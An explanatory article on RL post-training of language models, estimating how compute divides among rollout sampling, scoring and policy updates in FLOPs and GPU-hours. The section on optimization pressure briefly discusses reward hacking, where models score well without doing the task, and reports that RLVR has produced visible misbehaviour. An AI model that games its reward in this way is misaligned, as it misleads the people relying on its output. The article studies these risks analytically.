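# Counting sampling, scoring and weight updates in the post-training compute of language models

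## What happens in a round of reinforcement learning, and why does its compute matter?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system produces an output, a judge of some kind gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL to turn a raw text predictor into something people can work with. The computing power this takes ("compute") was once a minor part of a model's cost and is now a substantial one. Some commentators now treat its size as evidence of how far RL has shaped the model's behaviour.

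### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with a half-sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

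Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides it into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of good answers. Preference tuning trains the model to produce answers that a learned model of preferences scores highly. Its best-known form is RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead scores answers with a program called a verifier, which can, for example, run unit tests or compare an answer with a known result. Because supervised fine-tuning is post-training but not RL, the share of compute that went to RL is different from the share that went to post-training,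 and the two are easy to confuse.

### One prompt through one round

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model being trained is called the policy, the RL term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a training system with three parts: a generator, an environment and a trainer.

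The generator holds a copy of the policy and writes several answers to the same prompt. It draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the answers differ. Each complete answer is called a rollout. For a model that uses tools, a rollout includes the whole episode, with its tool calls. Chen and colleagues say that 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt is usual, and 64 for a task as hard as writing low-level GPU code.

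The environment then scores the rollouts. For the median exercise, it runs each function in a sandbox, an isolated container for executing code, and bases the score on which tests pass. An essay has no such tests, so a reward model or a second language model has to score it, which takes longer.

Each rollout is then given an advantage, which is its score minus the expected score for its prompt. If two of eight functions pass every test and score 1, and the other six score 0, the expected score is the average, 0.25. Each passing function therefore has an advantage of +0.75, and each failing function has an advantage of −0.25.

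The trainer turns these numbers into a change of weights. For each rollout it works out in which direction the weights would have to move to make that rollout more probable, multiplies this direction by the advantage, and adds up the results. In symbols the step is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where x is the prompt, yᵢ the i-th rollout, Aᵢ its advantage, π the policy's probability for that rollout, and ∇ the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The two working functions become slightly more likely and the six broken ones slightly less. A real step pools many prompts; one of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, 512 in all. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next round begins.

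Many recipes penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

Training methods differ mainly in where the expected score comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will get, and the advantage measures how far the outcome exceeded the prediction. PPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of any token, which keeps the policy close to the version that generated the rollouts.

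Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average for its group, as in the median example. The original version also divides the difference by the spread of scores within the group. Verma traces the method to the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it to reduce the resources needed for training, and Chen and colleagues call it the open-source standard. When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

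In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers, a reward model or verifier scores them, and the top-scoring one is kept. This changes no weights, although a developer may afterwards fine-tune the policy on the selected answers.

### Operations, hours and utilisation

A forward pass runs the network once from input to output, turning tokens into probabilities. Writing a rollout takes roughly one forward pass for each new token, while a reward model can score the finished text in a single pass. A backward pass follows a forward pass and runs through the network in reverse to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the quantity the developer wants to raise or lower. Generating and scoring answers require only forward passes, while updating the policy requires both forward and backward passes.

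The compute for a round has three main parts. Sampling compute is used to generate rollouts, scoring compute to evaluate them with reward models, judges or verifiers, and update compute to run the forward and backward passes that change the policy's weights. If a recipe includes a reference model or a critic, each adds its own passes.

Compute is commonly measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOPs here means a number of operations, not a rate. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, whether it is calculating or waiting. The two are connected by utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak operations per second that a workload achieves. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour, but at 10.5% utilisation it performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁷. The trainer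 had that utilisation in a coding run that Chen and colleagues carried out on a model with 235 billion weights, and it spent 30% of the time waiting for rollouts. Each stage's share of a training run can therefore be quite different in FLOPs and in GPU-hours.

### From compute share to optimization pressure

Optimization pressure, or selection pressure, is how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones, regardless of how much compute it uses. It matters to people worried about the safety of language models because the score is only a proxy, as when a test suite is used to judge whether a program works or a reward model is used in place of human judgement. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* connects this with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Under enough pressure, training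 may produce answers that score well but are bad. A model trained under little pressure has had less opportunity to learn to produce such answers.

Optimization pressure is hard to observe from outside, but developers sometimes publish compute figures or reveal enough to estimate them. People may therefore be tempted to infer that if post-training used a small share of the total compute, it applied little optimization pressure and left the model mostly as pretraining made it.

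It is hard to find an author who states the argument that baldly, but its parts are easy to find. The premise appears in SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* from June 2025, which reported that the laboratories' spending on RL was then generally small compared with their spending on pretraining (this measures money, a third unit). The conclusion resembles an older idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes from a paper called LIMA. On that hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. However, the corollary in LIMA concerns how few examples suffice to tune a model, not how much compute. It makes the conclusion more plausible but doesn't support the inference from the premise.

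The premise is now dated. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models solely to post-training and more RL compute, all on the same base model, GPT-4o. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes repeats a guess that RLVR accounts for 20% of total training compute, and allows that it might exceed 50%. These numbers are weak, since Byrnes first wrote the higher one from memory and changed it when a reader reported a lower guess from an AI system. Still, they support the reverse inference, that the pressure has grown because RL's share of compute has grown.

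A commenter on the LessWrong post *The persona selection model* says that in the scenario *AI 2027*, RL begins to have a significant effect on the model as its compute comes to eclipse that of pretraining. The post itself is more cautious. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They believe this partly because post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already had, which they expect may become less true as developers scale up post-training. They leave open whether their account will then fit less well, finding it plausible both that it stays as useful as it has been and that it becomes much less so. Anthropic's shorter version, *Persona selection model*, is also uncertain and mentions a possible worry about "longer and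 more intensive post-training". Their reasoning depends on how much the model learns during RL, and compute is a rough guide to that. The evidence they cite on this is mixed: in one study language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while in another small models seemed to acquire chess skills from scratch. Marks and colleagues also did not notice their account failing during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

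In slides that Noam Brown presented in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Stephen McAleer contrasts an old paradigm, in which a little post-training aligned a pretrained model and the problem was fairly well understood, with "high-compute RL agents" that are more capable, more goal-oriented and much harder to align. Brown partly disagreed. He thought that greater capability amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), but he saw no fundamentally new problem. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* also blames high-compute agentic RL for making everything harder, arguing that such training rewards consequences and that the right constraints are difficult to specify. That concern would also apply to a run that used little compute, so "high-compute" here is partly a label for a kind of training.

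Others accept that RL has grown but disagree with the conclusions usually drawn from it. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso grants that developers apply more and more RL pressure, but disputes the harm this is supposed to do, reporting that the models have only become better at following their developers' intentions. Byrnes argues that RL's compute is a poor measure of its influence. Pretraining gets a correction from every token, whereas RL may generate a very long answer to learn one score, so a GPU-hour of RL conveys orders of magnitude less information than one of pretraining. He roughly estimates that RLVR could take 50% of the compute and supply 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.

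One reader of Byrnes's post argued that the amount of information is a poor guide to importance, because a model's goals and dispositions may take up very little room in the weights and still be nearly all that counts, whereas the name of a bakery's speciality also takes up room but has no bearing on alignment. Byrnes broadly agreed. Another reader asked why companies would give a fifth of their compute to such an inefficient method. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that companies badly want and cannot get more cheaply, except by copying a model that already has it. A further reply argued that a sensible company spends on each method until the next GPU-hour is worth about the same in either, so an 80/20 split reflects value at the margin and not how much each method contributed overall. I find this the most useful remark, because it explains how RLVR could have a large share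 of compute but a small total influence. That small influence does little to reassure Byrnes, who thinks that if a modest amount of RLVR has already produced visible misbehaviour, that is a bad sign for models that get more of it.

The measured share of a model's compute that went to post-training depends on which passes one counts, in which unit, and against which total. Published shares range from very small for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, to large for recent models. Whether any compute figure measures optimization pressure is a separate question, and optimization pressure has several competing definitions.

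Accurate compute figures would still not measure the pressure toward high-scoring answers, as the median exercise shows. Suppose that the policy has improved and all eight functions now pass. Eight answers of the same length take as much compute to write and test as before, but every advantage under GRPO is zero, so the round favours no answer over any other. Best-of-n, by contrast, can strongly favour high-scoring answers with no update compute. The original inference and its reverse both assume that compute indicates pressure, and calculating the share of compute more accurately does not support that assumption.

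## How many operations do sampling, scoring and updating each take?

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights, so counting the weights gives a fair estimate of the compute. Let N be the number of weights the model uses for each token. A forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token and a backward pass about 4N, so sampling a token takes about 2N FLOPs and training on it, which needs both passes, takes about 6N. By this count, the update takes the most compute in a simple round of RL, and sampling exceeds it only under particular conditions.

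### Where the 2, the 4 and the 6 come from

For each token, a forward pass multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That takes 2 FLOPs per weight, or 2N per token for a model with N weights. Later papers usually cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for this estimate.

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes two gradients. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* works through the case of a single d × d weight matrix W, which maps an input x to an output y = Wx. The forward pass takes d² multiply-adds. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the objective with respect to y. Computing the gradient with respect to x, which is used to continue into the previous layer, takes another d² multiply-adds. Computing the gradient with respect to W takes d² more, one for each pair of input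 and output entries. The total is 3d² multiply-adds, or 6d² FLOPs, and summing over all the matrices in the network gives 6N. Applying the gradient takes a few more operations per weight, but only once per step, and each step covers many thousands of tokens.

Sampling also takes about 2N operations per token, in both of its phases. In the prefill phase, the generator processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. In the decode phase, it runs one forward pass for each new token, using the cache instead of processing the earlier text again.

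The trainer must run the finished rollout through the network a second time, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer and the generator overwrites them as it reuses the same memory from one layer to the next. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2N for the engine that generates the sequence and 6N for the engine that reprocesses it, for a total of 8N.

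Suppose the policy has 8 billion weights and writes eight functions of 500 tokens each for the median exercise. Ignoring the prompt, sampling takes 2 × 8×10⁹ × 4,000 = 6.4×10¹³ FLOPs and the update takes 1.92×10¹⁴.

### The cost per token, recipe by recipe

The table below assumes that every model in the recipe has N weights, that each model processes each token once per pass, and that the trainer uses each token once.

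| Recipe | Sampling | Reference model | Reward model | Critic | Policy update | Total | Share of sampling | Share of policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and update only | 2N | – | – | – | 6N | 8N | 25% | 75% |
| Adding a reference model | 2N | 2N | – | – | 6N | 10N | 20% | 60% |
| Adding a reward model | 2N | 2N | 2N | – | 6N | 12N | 17% | 50% |
| PPO, adding a critic | 2N | 2N | 2N | 8N | 6N | 20N | 10% | 30% |

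Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the first two totals for GRPO with a rule-based reward, which are 10N per rollout token with a reference model and 8N without one. The last row follows from formulas by Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. In these formulas, the critic takes 2N for a forward pass to predict the reward, then 6N for the forward and backward passes that train it on the result. Its total of 8N is more than the 6N for the policy's update. The two updates together take 12N of the 20N, or 60%.

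Sampling takes at most a quarter of the operations in each of these recipes. Even adding every forward-only pass brings the share to half in the third row and 40% in the fourth. Besta and colleagues nevertheless call rollout generation the dominant bottleneck of PPO and GRPO because of the time it takes. The generator has to produce the tokens of a rollout one after another, while the trainer can process them in parallel.

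Different combinations of operations can give the same total per token. The 12N in the table includes a reward model, but a recipe without one can also reach 12N. PPO-family methods compare the current policy's probabilities with those of the policy that wrote the rollout. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts GRPO at 10N, assuming that the trainer takes these older probabilities from the update's own forward pass, which is exact when it makes one update per batch. Computing them in a separate pass raises the total to 12N. *sGPO* (2026) also starts from 10N, but reaches 12N by allowing for software overhead. Likewise, a total of 8N need not include any sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so it needs only 6N for the update and 2N for the reference model.

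The scoring column depends most on the recipe. A verifier that compares an answer with a known result runs no neural network and adds almost no operations. A reward model with R weights adds 2R operations per token, and R can differ from N. Leaving the reference model aside, sampling and scoring together take more operations than the update when 2N + 2R exceeds 6N, that is, when the reward model is more than twice the size of the policy.

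Some developers use reward models of that size. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight policy on mathematics problems, first with rule-based rewards and then with a 7-billion-weight process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. In the runs that earned the most reward, the update's estimated share was about 72% with rule-based rewards and about 44% with the reward model. They trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, which somewhat reduces the compute for the update. Training the full weights at the same model sizes would take 6 billion FLOPs per token for sampling, 14 billion for scoring and 18 billion for the update, so the update's share would be 47%. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score takes even more compute because it also generates tokens.

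### When sampling costs more than the update

The table holds only if the generator processes exactly as many tokens as the trainer does. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two separately. If the generator processes D_s tokens in a round and the trainer processes D_u, the round costs

2N·D_s + 6N·D_u.

Suppose that the trainer goes over the same data E times, and let r be the number of tokens processed in generation for each distinct token trained on. Sampling then costs 2N·r for each of those tokens and the update costs 6N·E. Sampling is the larger of the two when

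r > 3E,

and its share of their sum is r/(r + 3E). With one pass over the data, the generator has to process more than three tokens for every token that the trainer uses. With four passes it has to process more than twelve, and at r = 1 sampling has a share of only 8%. If a reference model also reads each trained token once, sampling takes more than half of the whole round only when r exceeds 3E + 1.

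Several common practices increase the update's share of operations further, including processing a shared prompt only once during sampling. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026) describes GRPO baselines for a model that answers questions about videos, in which the generator processes the prompt and video once for a group of eight rollouts. With a 1,000-token prompt and eight 500-token answers, the generator processes 5,000 tokens, while a trainer that runs each answer with its own copy of the prompt processes 12,000. In that case, r is about 0.4 and the update takes 88% of the operations for sampling and updating combined.

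Training on text that the policy did not write has a similar effect. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* counts the operations for LUFFY, a method that uses seven rollouts and one ready-made expert solution per question. The expert solution takes 17% of the operations even though it needs no sampling. Replaying old rollouts raises E. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compares a replay method with ordinary GRPO on the same model, so N cancels and only the token counts matter. It holds update FLOPs equal, which favours ordinary GRPO because the replay run then generates fewer tokens.

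Sampling takes more compute than updating only if the generator does work that never reaches the trainer. The simplest example is discarding rollouts. In best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning on the winner, r is about n, so with 16 answers of equal length, sampling takes 16/19, or 84%, of the sampling and update compute. In a GRPO run that discards some of its groups, sampling takes more compute than updating only if the run discards more than two thirds of its tokens. Some methods also generate text for other purposes. *sGPO* draws eight samples for every query in a profiling pass that involves no training. One of the video baselines samples four extra rollouts to compute part of its reward and trains on the other eight. If all twelve are equally long, r is only 1.5.

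A method that never runs a backward pass has no break-even point. Evolution strategies make many randomly perturbed copies of the weights, let each copy generate answers, and move the weights toward the perturbations that scored well. Apart from scoring, all the operations in such a run go to sampling, at 2N per token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares the method with GRPO on a 3-billion-weight model. Evolution strategies used 90,000 rollouts and GRPO used 19,200, but GRPO took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations in total because it needed five times as many per token and its rollouts were longer.

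### A run in which generation took 89%

Agents that work over many turns can go well past the break-even point. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8.19 billion weights, on retail tasks from τ²-Bench, in which the model talks to a simulated customer and calls the shop's software. The run had 50 batches of 20 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or 16,000 rollouts. Counting 2N FLOPs per token in generation and 6N per token in training, they estimated a total of 4.6×10¹⁹ FLOPs, with 89% from generation and 11% from training.

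These shares imply that the generator processed about 24 tokens for each token trained on. Generation took 89/11 ≈ 8.1 times as much compute as training, and a token takes three times as much compute in training as in generation, so the ratio is 8.1 × 3 ≈ 24. The published counts of 2.49 billion tokens processed by the generator and 0.108 billion trained on give a ratio of 23. The difference comes from rounding the shares.

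Discarded groups explain part of the gap. The run dropped every group whose 16 rollouts all received the same reward, because the advantages in such a group are all zero. This left between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch. If the groups were about equally long, the discarded ones account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would not be enough on its own to reach the break-even.

The remaining factor of nine or more has to come from inside the rollouts. The generation figure covers both prefill and decode, so it includes what the model read as well as what it wrote, about 156,000 tokens per rollout. The rollouts that survived the filter averaged between 7,000 and 17,000 tokens each in training. A transcript of that length can lead to 156,000 processed tokens if the model rereads the conversation so far at every turn. If each of k turns adds the same amount of text, rereading from the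 start multiplies the tokens by (k + 1)/2, which is 10.5 for twenty turns. Gill and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns. They do not separate first readings from repeated ones, so this explanation is an inference from their totals, but it is hard to see what else could account for a factor of nine.

The chips may have performed fewer operations than this, depending on the cache. A generator that keeps its cache between turns processes only the new text, so counting 2N operations for every prefill token overstates the work. Without any rereading, r would be at most about 2.5, and sampling would take at most 45% of the total. The 89% is therefore a good estimate only for an agent that starts each turn with an empty cache.

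Gill and colleagues used the imbalance to save compute by training a small predictor to stop rollouts whose outcome already looked settled. One setting cut generation to 1.25 billion tokens and saved 47.3% of the FLOPs, even with a generous estimate of the predictor's own compute. The policy trained with this setting solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after the full run and 20.8% before training.

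### What the estimates leave out

The 2N covers only the work done with weights. Attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, also multiplies the tokens' representations with one another, and this work grows with context length. For a model with L layers, width d and a context of C tokens, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* adds 2LCd FLOPs per token to the forward pass. In the usual design N is about 12Ld², so attention adds a fraction C/(12d) to the 2N. The paper treats this addition as small when C is below 12d, but near that limit it almost doubles the compute of a forward pass. For a model of width 4,096, the limit is about 49,000 tokens. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) has an attention term twice as large because it counts every pair of tokens. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, halves the count because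 a token attends only to earlier ones.

Long contexts change the total number of operations more than they change each stage's share. According to the derivation in *CWM*, the backward pass through attention also takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the update still takes three times as many operations as sampling for the same rollout in the same context. The shares change when sampling and updating handle contexts of different lengths, or when an agent reprocesses a long conversation at every turn.

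Very small models need another correction, for the step that turns the network's final output into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the number of operations in a forward pass as 2N × (1 + a context term + a vocabulary term). Both terms shrink as N grows if the context and vocabulary stay the same size.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to be the number of active weights, because using the full number would inflate the count for every pass of the policy by the same factor. That mistake would not change the shares in a recipe with no other models, but it would in one with a separate reward model. Suppose the policy has 200 billion weights, 20 billion of them active, and a conventional reward model has 70 billion. Per token, sampling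 takes 40 billion FLOPs, scoring 140 billion and the update 120 billion. Scoring is the largest share at 47%, but using the policy's full size would give 8%.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the compute for an update by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added alongside them. The trainer still has to pass gradients back through the frozen weights, but it no longer needs a gradient for each of them, which removes one of the three multiplications. Thinking Machines puts the compute at slightly more than two thirds of full training, or about 4N per token, which lowers the break-even from 3E to 2E. Wilhelm and Kao use a factor of at least 0.85, which gives about 5.1N. The lower figure looks safer where attention is a small part of the compute, because it follows from counting multiplications, while the 0.85 is a setting in a formula. Gill and colleagues trained adapters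 but counted the full 6N. At 4N, generation would account for 92% of the compute in their run instead of 89%.

Activation recomputation has the opposite effect. To save memory, the trainer discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. As the Megatron-LM paper notes, this adds a forward pass, so the update takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of three. The update then takes 8N operations per token, its share in the simplest recipe is 80%, and the break-even is 4E.

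Speculative decoding can make sampling considerably faster, but it takes more operations. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. The operations used on rejected tokens are wasted. If the policy processes five positions and gains three tokens, it uses 10N/3, or about 3.3N, operations per token, not counting the draft model. The update would still take nearly twice as many operations per token.

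## Why does sampling take most of the GPU time?

In a simple round of RL, the update takes three times as many operations as sampling, but developers who time their runs usually find that the GPUs spend longer on sampling. This is because a GPU performs far fewer operations per second when generating text than when training on it. During generation, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and in many systems it also waits for other GPUs to finish generating.

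### Waiting for memory

A GPU has to load a model's weights from memory into its processor every time it uses them. Decoding adds one token to an answer per forward pass, so the GPU loads all the weights again for every token.

An illustrative GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and read 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. The policy with 8 billion weights occupies 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. When the GPU writes a single answer, it has to read all the weights for each token, which takes 5.3 milliseconds. The 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for that token take 0.016 milliseconds, so the GPU spends 0.3% of its time calculating.

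Generators reduce this waste by writing many answers at once, so that the GPU produces one token for every answer each time it reads the weights. About 330 simultaneous answers would keep the processor busy if the GPU had only the weights to read, but at every step it must also read each answer's cache of earlier tokens. At 130 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for such a model, the cache for a 16,000-token answer takes up about 2 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has room for the weights and about 30 of these caches. Reading all of that takes 26 milliseconds, during which the processor does half a millisecond of work with the weights, so utilisation is about 2%.

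In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report measurements that show the effect of batching. One copy of their generator was working on 24 answers and produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another had one answer left and produced 103. When they moved five answers from the first copy to the second, the first slowed only to 1,415 tokens per second and the second sped up to 765. Total output rose by 40% on the same hardware.

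Scoring and training avoid most of this waiting because they process a finished answer in parallel, so one reading of the weights can serve thousands of tokens. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the passes through the reference model, reward model and critic as prefill, the same kind of work as reading a prompt. A judge that writes out its reasoning is an exception because it also has to decode.

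### Waiting for the longest answer

In a synchronous system, the trainer starts only when every answer in the batch is complete. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from 64 GPUs during maths training of a model with 32 billion weights, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The GPU that finished first stood idle for about 76% of the sampling phase. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of the answers in a batch of 512 ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% reached the length limit.

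The last few answers also use the GPUs that are still working inefficiently. With so few answers left, each read of the weights produces only a handful of tokens. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured 103 tokens per second for a single answer.

### What the profiling studies measured

In most published profiles, sampling takes well over half of the time for a training step. The lowest figures here come from Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), who ran their own measurements for their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-32B with synchronous GRPO on 16 Ascend processors, Huawei's counterpart to GPUs, and timed the first 60 steps.

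| Study | Model | Answers | Sampling's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Maths, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Maths, beyond 8,000 tokens | Over 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Lengths from production traffic | 49% |
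| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | The same prompts, longer answers | 58% |

Answer length explains much of the spread in sampling's share. In each of the three studies, the share rose as answers became longer. Gholipour and colleagues took their prompt and answer lengths from a recording of requests to a Microsoft Azure service in October 2024, and they attribute their lower share to the shorter answers. Because the lengths were recorded, answers in their run also could not grow as they usually do during reasoning training. In He and colleagues' maths run, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so sampling's share can be very different early and late in the same run.

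Sampling's share of the time also depends on the recipe and hardware. Wang and colleagues report that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF with four models, where the reference model, reward model and critic all add time to the rest of the step. A slow verifier or a slow transfer of weights to the generator also lowers sampling's share without making sampling faster.

These profiles are probably not typical of all RL. He, Xi, Wang, Zhang and their colleagues each measured sampling to motivate a tool that speeds it up, so they had reason to study workloads where sampling is slow. Their results are good evidence for reasoning models with long answers, but weaker evidence for RL on short conversations.

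Papers can also report a share of time as a share of compute. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that sampling accounts for up to 70% of training time at 16,000 tokens. They later say that it can consume 70% of "the computational resources", but the chart they cite breaks down latency. The later claim is correct if the resource is GPU-hours, but it does not mean that sampling accounts for 70% of the operations.

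### From operations to GPU time

To convert operations into GPU time, divide them by the chip's peak speed and by the utilisation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sampling runs at 5% utilisation and the update at 35%. For each token:

- Sampling takes 2N operations, and 2N / 0.05 = 40N in units of GPU time.
- The update takes 6N operations, and 6N / 0.35 ≈ 17N in the same units.

Sampling is then 25% of the operations but 40/57, or 70%, of the GPU time.

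More generally, let k be the update's utilisation divided by sampling's. As before, r is the number of tokens processed in generation for each distinct token trained on, and E is the number of training passes over the data. Sampling's share of the combined time is

rk / (rk + 3E).

Sampling and the update therefore take equal GPU time when rk = 3E, whereas they use equal numbers of operations when r = 3E. With one pass over the data and no discarded tokens, sampling takes more GPU time than the update when the update's utilisation is more than three times that of sampling.

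The result depends heavily on two utilisation figures that developers rarely publish, so Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, has to assume them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 0.15–0.35 for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and 0.05–0.20 for RL. The article's appendix gives 0.01–0.10 for RL. For the same operations, the appendix range would multiply GPU time by five at the low end and by two at the high end. Both RL ranges cover sampling and updating together. The example above has a combined utilisation of 8N/57N, or about 0.14, which is within the main text's range but above the appendix's.

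The 35% utilisation for updates may be too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports measured utilisation of 21% for steady pretraining and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Utilisation fell to 13.7% in later training on contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, partly because the calculation leaves out attention. Chen and colleagues measured only 10.5% for a trainer during RL. If the update runs at 10.5% and sampling at 5%, k is 2.1 and sampling takes only 41% of the time.

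The formula can also give k from sampling's measured share of the time. If the update takes all the remaining time, the 91% that He and colleagues measured implies a k of about 30. With the update at 35% utilisation, sampling would have an effective utilisation of about 1.2%, including the time GPUs stood idle. That is plausible given the 2% calculated above for a GPU that is full of long answers and never waits for others.

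### How open projects divide their GPUs

Many newer systems run sampling and training on separate GPUs. The RLHF Book calls the GPUs that sample "actors" and those that update the weights "learners". *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the simplest asynchronous arrangement, in which the actors generate the next batch with slightly outdated weights while the learners train on the current batch. Neither group has to wait if both take equally long, so the developer can shift GPUs toward the slower group. The resulting split directly measures how the run's GPU-hours divide between sampling and training.

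The published splits favour sampling:

- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 16 GPUs for rollouts and 8 for the learner, a ratio of 2:1, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) gives about five times as much compute for inference as for training, and about fourteen times in another run.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives ratios between 3.9:1 and 5.4:1 over a campaign of about four weeks, with up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training.

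For Beam, 80% to 84% of the GPUs were therefore generating text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a small group of nodes for training and a larger one for inference, but doesn't give counts. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), machines that generate rollouts can join or leave during the run, so the ratio can change.

A GPU split shows how many chips a developer assigned to each task, not how busy they were. The learner in *Olmo 3* waited for data 75% of the time. With five sampling GPUs for every learner GPU, a learner that waits that long holds 17% of the GPUs but uses only about 4% of the run's GPU-hours for updates. Reflection's engineers adjusted the number of simultaneous rollouts during the run, raising it when the trainer was waiting and lowering it when generation got too far ahead. In tests before the run, they found that adding rollouts beyond the generator's capacity slowed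 each one without raising total output.

A high ratio can also arise when the generator processes more tokens than the trainer, even if utilisation isn't low. If both groups of GPUs are always busy and the generator processes one token for each one trained on, a 2:1 split implies a k of 6. But some of these generators process many more. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, drops groups of answers with identical scores and samples replacements until the batch is full.

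Beam's generator cached each conversation, but when new weights arrived, it had to recompute the earlier text at the next turn. This is an exception to the estimate that an agent with a cache processes each piece of text only once. For much of the run, the recomputed text and the new material at each turn added up to more tokens than the generator produced, even though over 94% of its input came from the cache. The generator processes this input in parallel, so the input's share of GPU time is probably smaller than its share of tokens. According to Reflection's report, the token counts do not measure relative compute.

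### Faster sampling with the same learning signal

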